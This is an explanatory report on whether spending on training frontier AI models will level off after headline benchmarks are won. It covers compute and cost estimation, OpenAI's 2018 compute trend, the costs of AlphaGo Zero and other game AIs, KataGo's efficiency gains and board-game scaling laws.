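# Will spending on training frontier AI models level off once the headline benchmarks are won?

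## What is being measured, and what a plateau would mean

For more than a decade, developers have increased the computing power used to train the largest AI models several-fold a year. This report asks whether they will stop once their systems have won the headline benchmarks, which are famous tests and contests that bring the winner prestige, such as beating a Go champion. One argument is that developers spend the money to gain prestige, so the giant training runs should end when no prestigious benchmarks are left to win. However, there is evidence that more computing power keeps making models better.

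The answer depends on which spending counts as training. A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. The first stage, pretraining, has traditionally been the largest. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of tokens. Post-training then shapes the pretrained model, partly by showing it examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks whose answers a computer can check and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Inference means running a trained model, for customers or inside the laboratory. Training and inference overlap somewhat, because reinforcement learning requires the model to produce many attempted answers, which is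 itself inference.

A frontier model is one of the most capable, or most compute-intensive, at the time of its release.

### Training compute and how to estimate it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. FLOP per second is a different measure, used for the speed of a chip. Older papers often use the petaflop/s-day, the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for one day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) at 3 × 10^23 FLOP and GPT-4 (2023) at 2 × 10^25. It estimates that Grok 4, the largest known training run as of mid-2026, took about 5 × 10^26.

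Developers often leave the number out of their papers, so outsiders estimate it in one of two ways. If the size of the model and of its training data is public, they count the operations. Epoch AI, in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, explains where the count comes from. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, needs two calculations of about that size for each layer: one finds how the error depends on the layer's own parameters, and the other hands the error back to the layer before. That adds 4 FLOP, for a total of 6:

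training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The rule suits dense language models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a fraction of the network, so the formula counts only their active parameters. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek (2024) reports that DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Six times 37 billion times 14.8 trillion is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 38,000 petaflop/s-days. Using all 671 billion parameters would give a result 18 times too high.

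The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's advertised top speed that a real run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes for its database of models, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. One example in the notes is ImageGPT, a 2020 image model whose training took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s. A V100 peaks at 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so at an assumed utilisation of 30% the run comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

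Where both kinds of information exist, each method can check the other. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining on Nvidia's H800, which peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Combined with the operation count above, this implies a utilisation of about 35%, which is ordinary. DeepSeek did much of the work in a faster 8-bit format, and against that format's peak, which is twice as high, utilisation is about 17%. An 8-bit operation and a 32-bit operation each count as one FLOP, though the 8-bit one takes far fewer resources.

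These estimates are rough. Epoch AI groups its own by confidence, with a 90% range of threefold either way for the best, tenfold for the middle group and about 31-fold for the speculative ones. GPT-4's estimate is speculative because it is based on secondhand reports of the model's hardware and training time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts recent growth at roughly fivefold a year, so a tenfold error equals nearly a year and a half of growth. One or two lower-than-expected estimates therefore cannot show that growth has ended.

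### From operations to dollars

The simplest price for a training run is what it would cost to rent the chips. Dividing the FLOP by a chip's achieved speed gives chip-hours, and multiplying those by an hourly rate gives dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

DeepSeek estimated its model's training cost this way. The full training took 2.788 million H800-hours, all but about 124,000 of them in pretraining. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. The figure became famous, but it is easy to misread because, as DeepSeek says, it excludes the earlier research and the experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

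Rental prices also change. A one-year contract for an H100, a close relative of the H800 with faster memory and links, cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026, according to *The Great GPU Shortage*, a report by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. Chips rented on demand, without a long contract, cost more. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand H100 rate from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour in October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. DeepSeek's chip-hours would cost $4.7 million at the lowest of these rates and $12.5 million at the highest, even though the amount of computation is the same.

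Most large developers own their chips or rent them on private terms, so public rates tend to overstate their costs. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, prefer an amortised cost, which charges a run only for the value that the hardware loses while the run uses it. They assume that a chip's value falls about 28% a year, as better chips arrive. In their approximation,

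amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the continuous rate of depreciation that matches the 28% annual fall. Suppose a chip, with its share of servers and cabling, is worth $30,000 when the run begins. The run then pays about $1.10 for each hour of use, plus a small amount for electricity.

The estimated cost of a single model depends heavily on the method used. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 cost $40 million in amortised hardware and energy, but buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million. Estimates based on rental prices are, on average, about twice the amortised ones. The method matters much less for the trend, because the amortised and rental estimates grow at almost the same rate. A plateau should appear in either series as long as the method stays the same throughout.

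### OpenAI's 2018 analysis

The modern debate about this trend starts with OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). The company collected well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and whose published details allowed an estimate. They ranged from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network trained on two gaming graphics cards in under a week, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from Google's DeepMind that learned Go by playing against itself. OpenAI estimated AlexNet's training compute at 0.0054 petaflop/s-days from the operation count and 0.0058 from the hardware. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives AlphaGo Zero's as 1,860 petaflop/s-days, at a cost of very roughly $10 million.

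The ratio is a little over 300,000, or about 18 doublings. Over somewhat more than five years, that means one doubling about every three and a half months, or roughly a tenfold rise each year. (The original post had 3.5 months, as AI Impacts quoted it at the time; the current version has 3.4.) If compute had doubled only every two years, the pace OpenAI used for Moore's law, it would have risen sevenfold over the same period.

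Better chips explained part of the increase, but OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to run more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Before 2014, most results used one to eight graphics processors. By 2016, projects were using 10 to 100. Adding more brought little benefit until new methods, such as training on much larger batches of data at once, made the extra chips useful.

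OpenAI's analysis has two weaknesses as evidence about a plateau. OpenAI chose famous results, so its data are a poor guide to ordinary practice. The series also ends with an unusual system, AlphaGo Zero, which used most of its compute to simulate games for its own training data. In 2024, when Epoch AI refitted the trend for the ten most compute-intensive models, it excluded AlphaGo Zero and a related program as outliers. Including them lowered the estimated growth after 2018 from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year, so a single unusually compute-intensive project can make the years after it look like a slowdown.

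Carey concluded at the time that costs rising that fast would exceed any government or private budget within 3.5 to 10 years. That claim was about the compute used in individual training runs. OpenAI had warned that compute per model "differs greatly from total bulk compute", and noted that most neural-network computation already went to inference.

### Four quantities that people confuse

Arguments about whether "AI spending" will level off often slide between four different things.

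OpenAI plotted the compute used in the largest final training run, which is the run that produces the released model. Most scaling charts still show this measure.

The dollar cost of that run is only loosely tied to its compute, because chips improve and rental prices fluctuate. Chip performance per dollar has recently risen by about 50% a year, so repeating the same run a year later on newer hardware should cost about a third less, if rental prices reflect the improvement.

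Development compute is all the compute a developer uses to create models, including final runs, experiments, failed and unreleased models, the generation of training data and the internal use of models in research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with just under 10% going to final runs. Final runs took about 23% and 12% at MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Cottier and colleagues had earlier assumed that developing a model takes only 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. The results differ partly because Denain and Wu count a whole year of research, including work that led to no particular model, and because they count dollars where the earlier paper counted operations.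 Experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, so they take a larger share of the money than of the operations. Still, final runs were a minority of the spending at all three companies, despite their different sizes, so a chart of final runs misses most of what developers spend on making models.

Total spending on AI compute also includes inference and spending by organizations other than the frontier developers. In Epoch AI's breakdown, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two that year, after giving research the larger share in 2024. OpenAI's entire fleet made up only 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, by an Epoch AI estimate,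 and the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably held less than half.

Company spending totals in the news usually combine research and inference. For example, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but readers can't tell from these figures how much went into training.

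An invented example shows how far these quantities can diverge. A developer uses 10^26 FLOP to train its largest model in year 1 and the same amount in year 3, on chips with the same peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. In year 1, the run achieves 40% utilisation and chips rent for $2.00 an hour. By year 3, the developer has shifted part of the run from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which keeps chips less busy, so utilisation falls to 30%. A shortage has also raised the rent to $2.50 an hour. Meanwhile, the developer's researchers run many more experiments, and the public adopts AI products.

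| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest final run | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Chip-hours in that run | 69 million | 93 million |
| Cost of that run at rental prices | $139 million | $231 million |
| The developer's spending on development compute | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| World spending on AI compute | $20 billion | $80 billion |

Someone who watches only the top row will announce that scaling has stopped. The developer's finance department will have noticed nothing of the kind.

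### What would count as a plateau

A plateau means that one stated quantity stops growing for years. If training compute went from rising fivefold a year to doubling each year, that would be a sharp slowdown but not a plateau, because training runs would still be getting bigger.

Three years without a clear new record for compute used in a final training run would be a reasonable test of a plateau. At fivefold annual growth, the record should rise about 125-fold in that time, an increase that even speculative estimates would probably reveal. The test should consider the top several models together, so that one outlier like AlphaGo Zero doesn't make later growth look flat.

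The dollar cost of a training run plateaus when the most expensive runs stop getting more expensive, after adjusting for inflation and using one costing method throughout. Compute could keep growing during such a plateau, because a fixed budget buys more computation as chips improve. Something close to this may have happened before. OpenAI found that training compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, roughly in step with Moore's law, which is what fairly constant budgets and improving hardware would produce.

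Development compute has levelled off when the leading developers' combined yearly spending on it stops rising. A cut by one company would not be enough, because a rival may be making up the difference. Outsiders will find this plateau the hardest to detect, because they depend on leaks, stock-market filings and occasional disclosures.

Any measure of total spending should distinguish purchases from capacity. If the world bought the same amount of new AI computing power every quarter, purchases would have plateaued, but the installed stock would keep growing until old chips retired as fast as new ones arrived.

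The prestige argument is about sponsors who stop paying for giant runs, so its most direct prediction is about the largest final run and its cost. Development compute is the better measure of whether overall spending on training levels off. Even if the prestige argument were entirely right about training, total spending could keep rising because of inference alone.

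## The argument that spending ends when the prize is won

The prestige argument has four premises:

1. The largest training runs are demonstrations. Sponsors pay for them to show that a machine can do something famous.
2. Most of a demonstration's value goes to whoever makes it first.
3. After that, repeating or improving on the result earns little.
4. Once researchers know that a result is possible, they find cheaper ways to reach it.

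The conclusion is that spending on giant runs levels off after the famous targets fall.

No single author seems to have published the whole argument. The version above combines points that different people made, mostly between 2018 and 2021, in the debate after OpenAI's 2018 analysis. Several of these people did not accept the conclusion.

### Where the premises come from

The closest published argument is in an appendix to *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). Sevilla, Heim and colleagues suggested there that a few very compute-intensive projects, such as AlphaGo and GPT-3, might be "flagship" models, separate from ordinary research. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, had drawn heavy media attention, which they thought might justify the cost. They treated GPT-3 differently because OpenAI was selling access to it and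 could hope to earn the money back. They said that without inside knowledge they couldn't tell whether the flagships were a separate kind of project or a continuation of the existing trend.

The word "prestige" comes from an article in VentureBeat, a technology news site, published a week after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper in 2020. The article described such models as "prestige projects" that only showed that existing techniques could scale. Guy Van den Broeck, a computer scientist at UCLA, compared them to a very tall skyscraper in an oil-rich country, which takes a lot of money and engineering and sets a record without advancing science. But he also expected academics and companies to use the models, which would give them value beyond prestige.

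Sharir, Peleg and Shoham (2020), in *The Cost of Training NLP Models*, came close to the premise that repeating a result earns little. They complained that researchers wasted compute trying to top leaderboards, sometimes through thousands of runs in the hope that one would score well by chance. They expected this to become less common, but they saw no end to the use of large models and thought costs might rise further as researchers took on harder tasks.

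The premise about more efficient methods has the most evidence. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* cites OpenAI's finding that AlphaZero, a successor that also plays chess, matched AlphaGo Zero a year later with an eighth of the compute. OpenAI also retrained its program for the video game Dota 2, and the new version surpassed the original within three months, using a fifth of the compute.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) expresses this premise mathematically. It compares a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a frontier developer whose budget grows 3.57-fold a year. At first the frontier model pulls ahead. But each increase in compute reduces error by less than the one before, while both developers benefit from the same improvements in chips and algorithms. Eventually the gap in error peaks and then shrinks, so a huge budget ends up buying only a narrow lead.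 This result depends on algorithmic progress reaching everybody. The paper also does not address what a narrow lead is worth, and a sponsor might pay a great deal for one.

The premise that the largest training runs are demonstrations is harder to check, because OpenAI's series consists of famous results, and a list of famous results will include many projects meant to attract headlines.

### What AlphaGo Zero cost

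AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained to play the board game Go, is the strongest example for the prestige argument. Its training run was the largest in OpenAI's series.

Two different figures of $35 million circulate for the cost of AlphaGo Zero. The first is the price of hardware. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said the company had trained the system on machines that cost as much as $35 million and that other DeepMind projects also used. The second is an estimate of what an outsider would have paid to rent the chips. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) derives it from details in DeepMind's paper. In a three-day run, the program played 4.9 million games against itself, taking about 0.4 seconds per move on machines with four TPUs (Google's own AI chips) each. At an average of 211 moves a game, DeepMind would have needed about 1,595 of these machines. At Google's public price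 at the time, $6.50 per TPU-hour, that run would have cost about $3 million.

DeepMind then did a longer run of 40 days and 29 million games. The network had twice as many layers, which should roughly double the time per move:

29 million games × 211 moves × 0.8 seconds × 4 TPUs ÷ 3,600 × $6.50 ≈ $35.4 million

A single machine with four TPUs could have played only about 3,000 games in three days, but Nextgov's *DeepMind Has a Bigger Plan for Its Newest Go-Playing AI* (2017) reported that DeepMind had trained the system on one such machine.

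Carey used both figures to reach his estimate of about $10 million, the only point where the two resulting ranges overlap. He got $10–30 million from the hardware figure by allowing for the other projects that shared the hardware and adding costs such as electricity. For the rental price, he guessed that computing cost Google about a tenth of what it charged the public, which put the final run at around $3 million and the whole experiment, including earlier trials, at $3–10 million.

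The tenfold discount is the weakest step in Carey's estimate. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* says internal and public prices do differ widely, but that Google also had to pay to develop several generations of TPU. In 2018, OpenAI believed the hardware used for the largest training runs cost only single-digit millions to buy, which is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's figure. The true cost could easily be several times higher or lower than Carey's estimate.

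Even so, $10 million was a lot to spend on a Go program with no customers. Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* reports that DeepMind earned £40.2 million in 2016, all of it from other parts of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Staff and related costs came to £104.7 million, or $137 million, so one experiment may have cost about 7% as much. Sales cannot explain that spending, so DeepMind either wanted prestige or expected to learn something.

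The timing counts against the prestige explanation, because the most expensive Go run came after DeepMind had won the prize. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, and DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. Hassabis told reporters that AlphaGo "wasn't just about winning the game of Go" but was a step towards general learning algorithms, which DeepMind hoped to apply to proteins and new materials. DeepMind had an interest in saying this, but AlphaGo Zero's design fits the claim. It learned without human games, used one neural network where earlier versions had two, and dropped their hand-engineered features (DeepMind, 2017).

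The prestige argument predicts a plateau only if the prizes eventually run out. A defender could say that learning Go from scratch was a new prize, and perhaps it was, but if every new result counts as a prize, the prizes never run out.

DeepMind stopped the run while the program was still improving. "We needed the computers for something else," Hassabis said, in a TechCrunch report that the American Go Association quoted. This supports the premise that improving on a finished demonstration earns little, but not the conclusion that spending ends, because DeepMind used the computers for other work.

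### Two related arguments about cost and returns

Others at the time expected a slowdown for reasons unrelated to prestige. Jérôme Pesenti, who then led AI at Facebook, told a conference in July 2019 that the rising need for compute worried him. VentureBeat (2019) reported his view that companies like Facebook and Google were already reaching the most they could afford to spend on a single experiment. He still saw gains from more compute and expected its use to keep growing, but more slowly, because a tenfold rise every year was "just not possible". He wanted better software and hardware to replace brute force. The article's example was Pluribus, a poker program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University that could take on world-class players after being trained with $150 of cloud computing.

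This argument is about budgets. Pesenti was right that tenfold annual growth could not last, but the limit was much higher than he thought. Training Grok 4 took about 3,000 times as much compute as training AlphaGo Zero.

In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew a pessimistic lesson from the same trend. Many readers had taken OpenAI's finding as a sign that very capable AI was closer than they had thought. Garfinkel pointed out that they had only learned that the progress they had already seen had taken far more compute than they realized. That would mean they had been overestimating both the returns on compute and how long its growth could last.

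The correction could be large. Compute had doubled about 18 times, but under Moore's law it would have doubled fewer than three times. Anyone who assumed Moore's law would therefore have credited each doubling with about six times as much progress as it brought.

Garfinkel considered this the default reading, because people usually worry when a field's inputs grow much faster than its results. Drug companies, for example, have spent exponentially more on research while new drugs have appeared at a steady rate. Garfinkel allowed that AI might be different if its capabilities would jump once it passed some threshold, such as the computing power of a human brain, but doubted that anyone could make that case convincingly.

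*On AI and Compute*, a reply from March 2019, sets the problem out as an equation:

capability = compute × algorithms

If AI systems use more compute than people believed, then either their algorithms are worse than people believed or the systems are more capable. Garfinkel's conclusion follows only if people already knew how capable the systems were. The reply argues that they knew this too imprecisely, so there is some room to revise estimates of capability upward. It concedes that lowering estimates of the algorithms' quality is probably the right default. In the comments, its author agreed that Garfinkel would be right if researchers had a good measure of the distance to human-level AI and had known their position on it before OpenAI's analysis appeared.

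The discussion under the post shows how imprecise the judgements were. The reply had equated AlphaZero with a blackbird, based on a rough estimate of computing power. A commenter objected that blackbirds are vastly more impressive, since they cope with the real world and don't get millions of practice rounds. Neither side had measurements of how performance changes with compute, so the reply could weaken Garfinkel's inference but couldn't show that returns were high.

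If Garfinkel was right, low returns would make it harder to explain the spending by anything other than a desire for prestige, but they would not prove that motive.

### The sponsor's sum

A sponsor who acts on expected returns will pay for a training run if

prestige + product revenue + knowledge for the next model > cost

Prestige includes publicity and the recruits and investors it attracts. Product revenue is income from the model minus the cost of serving customers. Knowledge is anything the training run yields that makes later models better or cheaper to build.

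Once somebody wins the prize, the next similar run brings much less prestige. Whether the sponsor still pays for it depends on the other two terms. The table shows three invented runs, each costing $10 million, for which the value of prestige falls to $1 million after the prize is won.

| Value in $ millions | Prestige | Revenue | Knowledge | Total before the win | Total after the win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
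| Trophy | 12 | 0 | 3 | 15 | 4 |
| Mixed | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 | 13 |
| Product | 2 | 15 | 5 | 22 | 21 |

Only the trophy's sponsor stops spending. In the mixed case, the sponsor continues even though prestige is worth as much as revenue and knowledge combined. For the prestige argument to hold, revenue and knowledge together must therefore be worth less than the cost. Showing that developers love publicity, or even that it is their biggest reward, isn't enough. An outsider who watched only the first run could not tell the three sponsors apart, because all of them paid.

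The AlphaGo Zero evidence fits the trophy row if DeepMind valued the knowledge at less than the cost of the run. Nobody outside the company knows whether it did. Alphabet was willing to fund unprofitable research. DeepMind later lost $572 million in one year, according to *DeepMind Results Raise Questions*, and the AI critic Gary Marcus used those losses to question the direction of the field.

Language models changed how much revenue developers could expect. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a post from 2020, makes the opposite case to the prestige argument. It calls GPT-3 the first AI system with obvious and immediate economic value, and estimates that it cost $5 million in compute and perhaps $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and as much again on capital investment. With budgets that large, a model 100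 times larger than GPT-3, for $1 billion or more, looked affordable to anyone who expected to profit from it. The post predicted projects of that size within months, but GPT-4, which used nearly 70 times GPT-3's compute, came almost three years later.

The post also identifies a weak point in its own case. Trained models have no equivalent of the patents that protect new drugs, so if many companies build rival models, competition could drive the profit on each towards zero. Revenue could then fall short of cost, and spending could stall for reasons unrelated to prestige.

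A commenter on the post described how the knowledge term might work at OpenAI. According to the commenter, the company was betting that simple methods would keep improving with scale, so each success would persuade investors to fund a larger attempt. Prestige matters here too, but as a way to raise money for the next model.

### Predictions that separate the two views

A slowdown in training compute would not show on its own that the prestige argument is right. Sevilla and colleagues list several other possible causes, including chip shortages, the difficulty of building large computing clusters, and big models that companies never disclose. A 2022 analysis from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also predicted a slowdown, because training is expensive and AI chips are scarce. The useful predictions are those that depend on why sponsors pay:

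1. **New records after a win.** If prestige pays for the giant runs, a famous victory should bring years without a clear new record in training compute, unless sponsors find another target just as famous. If revenue and knowledge pay, records should keep coming whether or not anyone has just won a benchmark.
2. **Savings from cheaper methods.** A sponsor who wants a particular trophy will pocket the savings when it becomes cheaper to win. A developer who profits from better models will tend to spend them on a more capable one.
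3. **Compute that nobody sees.** Demonstrations need an audience, so prestige-seekers should put most of their compute into runs they can publicise. Developers who want revenue and knowledge should also spend heavily on experiments, unreleased models and dull commercial tasks, and may keep the details secret.
4. **The source of the money.** If revenue matters most, training budgets should grow with sales, or with investors' expectations of sales, and shrink when those disappoint, even if famous targets remain. If prestige matters most, budgets should depend on the supply of famous targets and have little connection to sales.

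## What happened to compute after Go was won

The years from 2017 to 2021 come closest to a natural test of these predictions. DeepMind had won the most famous contest in AI and then done the largest training run in OpenAI's data series, and until mid-2020 no developer was selling access to a large language model. A sponsor who only wanted to win famous contests had good reason to stop spending or look for another contest.

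### The runs on games

DeepMind and OpenAI turned to video games. OpenAI trained a program called OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight over a map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) puts its training compute at 770 petaflop/s-days, or 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, over ten months. OpenAI Five beat the world champions in April 2019.

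The Dota figure is about 40% of AlphaGo Zero's total, but it counts only the compute used to update the network, which was a small part of the project's total. It omits the practice games, which make up most of AlphaGo Zero's figure. OpenAI may therefore have used at least as much compute on Dota as DeepMind did on Go.

Estimates for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, have varied 40-fold. DeepMind reported that it trained 12 agents for 44 days, each on 32 TPUs. Alex Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a post on the forum LessWrong, turned this into an estimate:

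12 agents × 44 days × 86,400 seconds × 32 TPUs × 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 33% utilisation ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

This would put AlphaStar level with AlphaGo Zero. A commenter objected that an earlier calculation had given 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, based on a DeepMind blog post that seemed to describe 600 agents training for 14 days each. Lyzhov replied that the 600 were versions DeepMind had trained one after another within the same 14 days. Robi Rahman, who worked on the cost study by Cottier and colleagues, later found an error in Lyzhov's calculation. The formula used the speed of a four-chip board, but DeepMind had counted single chips. Rahman's corrected figure is 6 × 10^22 FLOP, well below AlphaGo Zero's.

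| System | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | DeepMind | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| AlphaZero, playing Go (2018) | DeepMind | about 2 × 10^22 |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | OpenAI | 6.7 × 10^22, without practice games |
| OpenAI Five, retrained (2019) | OpenAI | 1.3 × 10^22, without practice games |
| AlphaStar (2019) | DeepMind | 6 × 10^22 |

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) reported the eightfold compute saving from AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero and the fivefold saving in Dota. They warned that each was mainly the work of one group over a short time, so neither gives a rate to expect elsewhere.

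The Dota saving also has a particular cause. During the ten months of original training, the game's publisher kept changing the rules and OpenAI's engineers kept changing the network. Starting again each time would have cost too much, so the engineers modified the partly trained model more than 20 times. The retrained version had the final rules, code and network from its first day. Berner and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not have begun with this cheaper run, because the final code relied on lessons from the original one. OpenAI did the retraining only to check that the final code worked, and stopped it while the program was still improving. By then, the retrained version was beating the original in over 98% of games.

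### How KataGo made Go cheap

Outsiders needed a lot of compute at first to repeat DeepMind's Go results. Facebook's version of AlphaZero, ELF OpenGo, used 2,000 Nvidia V100 chips for about two weeks, or 74 chip-years. Then David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, built KataGo. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, a post on the firm's blog, KataGo began as a personal project outside work.

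*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo overtook ELF after training for 19 days on about 27 V100s. That is 1.4 chip-years, a fiftieth of what Facebook had used for ELF. It would cost about $30,000 at $2.48 per V100 per hour, a Google Cloud price from around 2021. AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run would have cost about $35 million at Google's public prices. That run trained a network twice as deep as ELF's, so KataGo had not necessarily matched AlphaGo Zero.

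KataGo learns in broadly the same way as AlphaZero. It plays against itself, searching through possible continuations before each move. A neural network guides the search by predicting which moves are promising and who will win. Training then adjusts the network so that its move predictions resemble the search results and its winner predictions match the actual winners. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

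Wu's first change was to vary the length of the search. Each game yields only one result, so the winner prediction benefits from many quick games. The move prediction needs long searches, because a short one rarely finds anything the network had not already suggested. AlphaZero used 800 search steps per move as a compromise. KataGo initially used 600 steps on a random quarter of its turns and 100 on the others, and learned only from the turns with long searches. The average was 225 steps per turn, so KataGo could play more than two and a half times as many games as with 600 steps on every turn.

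KataGo also changed how the search explores moves. AlphaZero adds random noise so that the search tries unexpected moves, but a good move can look bad at first, and the search may drop it too soon. KataGo gives each move it tries a minimum number of search steps. It then removes the extra steps from the training data, unless the move turned out well, so that the network doesn't learn to favor moves that turned out badly.

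Wu also changed the network's architecture and inputs. Its standard layers each process a small neighbourhood of the board. KataGo adds layers that summarise the whole board and feed the summary back into the local calculations. This helps because a threat in one corner can decide a fight in another. The network also receives some facts that AlphaZero had to learn, such as whether a player can capture certain stones by a well-known forcing sequence.

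Finally, KataGo also learns to predict the opponent's next move, the final score and who will end up owning each point on the board. Errors in the ownership predictions show which areas the network misjudged, which a win or loss alone does not reveal.

Wu measured the effect of each change by removing each in turn, training KataGo for about two days and calculating how much longer it needed to reach the same strength.

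| Change removed | Training time needed |
|---|---|
| Mix of long and short searches | 1.37 times |
| Guaranteed search steps, later removed from the data | 1.25 times |
| Whole-board summaries | 1.60 times |
| Prediction of the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Predictions of ownership and score | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55 times |

These factors multiply to about 9, which leaves much of the fiftyfold reduction in compute unexplained. Wu suspects the benefit was larger than the tests showed, because several of the changes became more valuable as training went on, and attributes some of the rest to better engineering. KataGo also started with a small network and moved to the full-sized one only after seven and a half days. By Wu's rough formula, running the first network took about a twenty-fourth as much computation as running the last.

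Ordinary debugging mattered too. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* says the 19-day run overtook an earlier one-week run in just over three days, on slightly less hardware, after Wu had fixed some major bugs.

These methods don't automatically transfer to other problems. The methods in the last two rows of the table, which together account for a factor of about 2.6, use features specific to Go. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which is modeled most closely on KataGo, cautions that even the best division between long and short searches may differ in chess, where games are shorter.

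Training on Go also continued after it became cheap. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo's later networks took more than 15,000 V100-days to train, about 29 times as many as the run that overtook ELF, or around $900,000 at the same rental price. KataGo's supporters used some of the savings to make a stronger program, long after doing so could make headlines. But by a rough conversion to FLOP, the total compute was still only about a third of what DeepMind had used in 2017.

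### What a given strength costs

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much compute it takes to reach a given playing strength as a game gets harder. The game was Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Hex works on a board of any size, so Jones could adjust its difficulty. Training about 200 AlphaZero-style programs on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 took only 500 hours on gaming graphics cards.

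Jones rated the programs on the Elo scale, on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win, and set perfect play at zero. The best rating for a given amount of compute followed a simple formula once a program had begun to improve on random play:

Elo ≈ 510 × log10(training FLOP) − 430 × board width − 4,400, up to a maximum of 0

Ten times as much compute adds about 500 Elo. A program with twice its opponent's compute wins roughly two-thirds of its games. Adding one to the board's width multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so going from 3×3 to 9×9 multiplies it by nearly 120,000.

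On a 9×9 board, the formula predicts perfect play at about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP, after which more training adds nothing. A sponsor who wants only the prestige of beating the human champion can often stop sooner. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that a predictable relation between compute and playing strength lets developers choose the strength first and budget for it. But a sponsor who moves on to a harder game will face a much larger bill. Spending on each game can therefore fall once somebody wins it, while the cost of the newest target keeps rising.

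Jones found that developers can also substitute training for inference. A program given ten times as much training played equally well with about a fifteenth of the search before each move. The reverse also holds, so a developer who spends less on training may have to spend more on running the program.

Jones studied only Hex and thought its simple rules might explain why the results were so regular. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a similar relation in Connect Four and Pentago. If the relation also holds for Go, DeepMind could have made AlphaGo Zero stronger with the same compute by training a network up to 100 times larger for fewer steps. Some of the money spent on training it would then have been wasted. But Go is a far bigger game than Connect Four or Pentago, and a smaller network chooses moves faster, which helps in timed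 games.

### Did the largest run stop growing?

In a post about the whole field, Lyzhov added the largest projects since 2018 to OpenAI's chart and found that the compute used by the biggest run had doubled less than once in three years, after doubling about ten times in the previous three. Staying on the old trend would have required a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3, costing $200 million to $1.5 billion. Lyzhov concluded that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI described it.

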